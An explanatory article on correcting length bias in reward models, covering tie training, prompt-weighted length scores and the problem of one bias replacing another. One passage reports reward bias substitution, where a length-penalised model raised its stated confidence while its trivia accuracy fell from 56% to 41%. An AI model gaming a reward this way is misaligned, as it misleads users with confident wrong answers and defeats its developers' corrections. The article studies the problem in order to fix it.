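Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally useful responses that differ in an irrelevant feature. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the developer collects the ties and then trains on them. The developer labels each response in a tie the winner half the time, at random.

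Suppose a reward model scores a padded response 1 point above an equally useful original. The loss is 0.31 if the random label favours the padded response and 1.31 if it favours the original, for an average of 0.81. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 with either label. Training on the tie therefore reduces the credit for padding.

The reduction depends on how many ties there are and how much they differ in length. If length is the only feature and the predicted preferences are close to 50%, Moya and colleagues' analysis gives the reward per word as

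w = 2 × mean(g) / mean(g²)

where g is the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the earlier example, the longer response won 52.5% of 100 pairs, each with a gap of 100 words. The mean of g is 5 and the mean of g² is 10,000, so w is 0.001. Ties add nothing to the sum of g on average, but they increase the sum of g², which makes w smaller.

| Ties added to the 100 pairs | Reward per word | Predicted win rate with 1,000 extra words |
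|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 73.1% |
| 100 with a gap of 100 words | 0.0005 | 62.2% |
| 300 with a gap of 100 words | 0.00025 | 56.2% |
| 100 with a gap of 300 words | 0.0001 | 52.5% |

*Calculated from the linear approximation in Moya and colleagues*

With random labels, the reward per word never quite reaches zero, because the original pairs still favour length. *Style-Debiased DPO* instead labels every tie against the style that the original pairs favour, and weights these labels to cancel the average difference. This removes more of the bias but requires an assumption about the data that random labels don't need.

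Ties can also remove useful credit. In the same example, 13 of the longer responses made a useful point that the reward model couldn't detect, and the reward for length partly made up for that. After training on ties, the reward model gives less credit for padding, but also less for those 13 responses.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, tried to get the same benefit from fewer ties. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so they selected the ties whose responses differed most in score. In one experiment, they added emojis to pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The safe response was always preferred, and usually had more emojis in the training data but fewer in the test data. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose correctly 68.4% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 59.3% with 500 random ones. On a hotel-recommendation task,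 it was correct 92.1% of the time with selected ties and 74.6% with random ones.

Neither task concerns length. Removing emojis makes a reliable tie because it leaves the words unchanged, whereas shortening a response may remove something useful. The researchers acknowledge that how to construct reliable ties is still an open problem. Human raters could supply some if developers let them mark two responses as tied, although a tie may only mean that the rater saw no difference.

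### When a correction removes what people want

Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the prompt, so a correction that treats all prompts alike will do harm. They expect users to want detail when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, but a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. Their own method keeps both of ODIN's outputs and adds a third that depends on the prompt:

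reward = quality score + (prompt weight × length score)

They compared four reward models on WebGPT, using Vicuna-7B as the base. The balanced version uses Singhal and colleagues' method of balancing labels by length.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation between reward and length | Errors when the shorter response won | Errors on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
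| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

*Results from Bu and colleagues*

Both earlier corrections made the reward model more accurate on pairs that the shorter response won, but less accurate overall. That may mean they removed credit for thoroughness. However, if the raters had a length bias, even a perfect correction would lower measured accuracy, because it would disagree with some of their labels. The error rates imply that the shorter response won only about 41% of the test pairs, so a model that always chose the longer response could have matched the balanced model's accuracy.

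Bu and colleagues call the pairs that the shorter response won "length-neutral" and the rest "length-sensitive". This classification depends on which response won, not on what the prompt asked for, so the results in the table can't show that the model learned which prompts need long answers. The model's advantage also varied, and with Llama 3 8B as the base model it was less accurate than the ordinary reward model (63.3% compared with 64.5%). When they tested the Vicuna-7B models on part of Anthropic's data, both earlier corrections lost less than half a percentage point.

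The language models trained with these methods provide evidence that depends less on the original labels. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a model trained on the ordinary reward, which averaged 261 tokens. The model trained on balanced data averaged 125 tokens and won 25% of comparisons while losing 45%, so its responses had probably become too short. ODIN's model averaged 206 tokens and was nearly even, with 28% won and 31% lost. The model from the prompt-weighted method averaged 228 tokens and won 37% while losing 28%. A simple preference for length wouldn't explain that result, since its responses were shorter than the ordinary model's, so adjusting for the prompt looks promising.

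### When a correction makes something else worse

A language model can still raise its score in other ways after the reward for length is removed. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The length penalty described earlier cut their model's average response from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered accuracy on open trivia questions from 56% to 41%. The model's confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. The probability that it was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

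A correction can also appear to work when it doesn't. Lamparth and colleagues retested one that estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Over all AlpacaEval responses, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a language model is trained on differences between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter responses higher, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

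A review of 30 published works on correcting bias in reward models found that none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed one bias without introducing or worsening another. The review recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models or to select from their responses. Developers should then measure confidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and correctness as well as length.

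One option is to correct for several features at once. BIASREDUCER, by Liu and colleagues, does this by editing only the last layer of an existing reward model. It first learns which adjustments reduce the influence of features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Then, for each new set of responses, it applies the adjustments for the features that affect the scores most. On the Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the voters' choice, it raised average agreement from 33% to 51%. It also improved accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, two other tests of bias.

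Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model to train language models. An automated judge found less unnecessary text and less sycophancy in the models' responses, with about the same quality. This addresses part of the concern raised by Lamparth and colleagues, but correcting a list of features can't rule out a shift to a feature that isn't on it. The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows why developers should also check factual accuracy directly.

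### Choosing a remedy

Suppose a developer's raters choose the longer response in 62% of pairs. To find out how much of this comes from skimming, the developer randomly splits 800 similar pairs in half. Raters judge one half in the usual way. For the other half, they are paid by the word and answer a question about a random part of each response. With 400 judgements in each half, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 7 percentage points, so only a larger difference would be good evidence that the changes had an effect.

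If the longer response's win share falls to 50% in the second half, most of the effect probably comes from skimming, and the developer should change the collection procedure. Raters should then rejudge the most important old pairs under the new conditions, starting with the longest. Correcting the reward model would be a poor substitute. If raters chose a longer response because they never reached the false claim at its end, removing the credit for length might make the reward model score the two responses equally. The response with the false claim should score lower, and the reward model can learn that only from a rater who noticed the claim.

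If the win share stays near 62%, skimming probably isn't the main cause, but raters may still be rewarding apparent effort or knowledge. The developer can test this by asking the careful raters to compare each response with a padded version of it. If they choose the padded version half the time or less, the original preference is more likely to reflect thoroughness.

In that case, the developer should keep the labels and avoid a uniform length penalty, which would discourage the content that raters wanted. The reward model may still score responses higher for padding. Adding training pairs that label a response and its padded version as tied would reduce this effect. The developer should add these pairs gradually and stop if the reward model starts to give low scores to longer responses that careful raters prefer. If users want detail for some prompts and brevity for others, a length score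 that depends on the prompt, as in Bu and colleagues' method, is a better fit than removing length from the reward.
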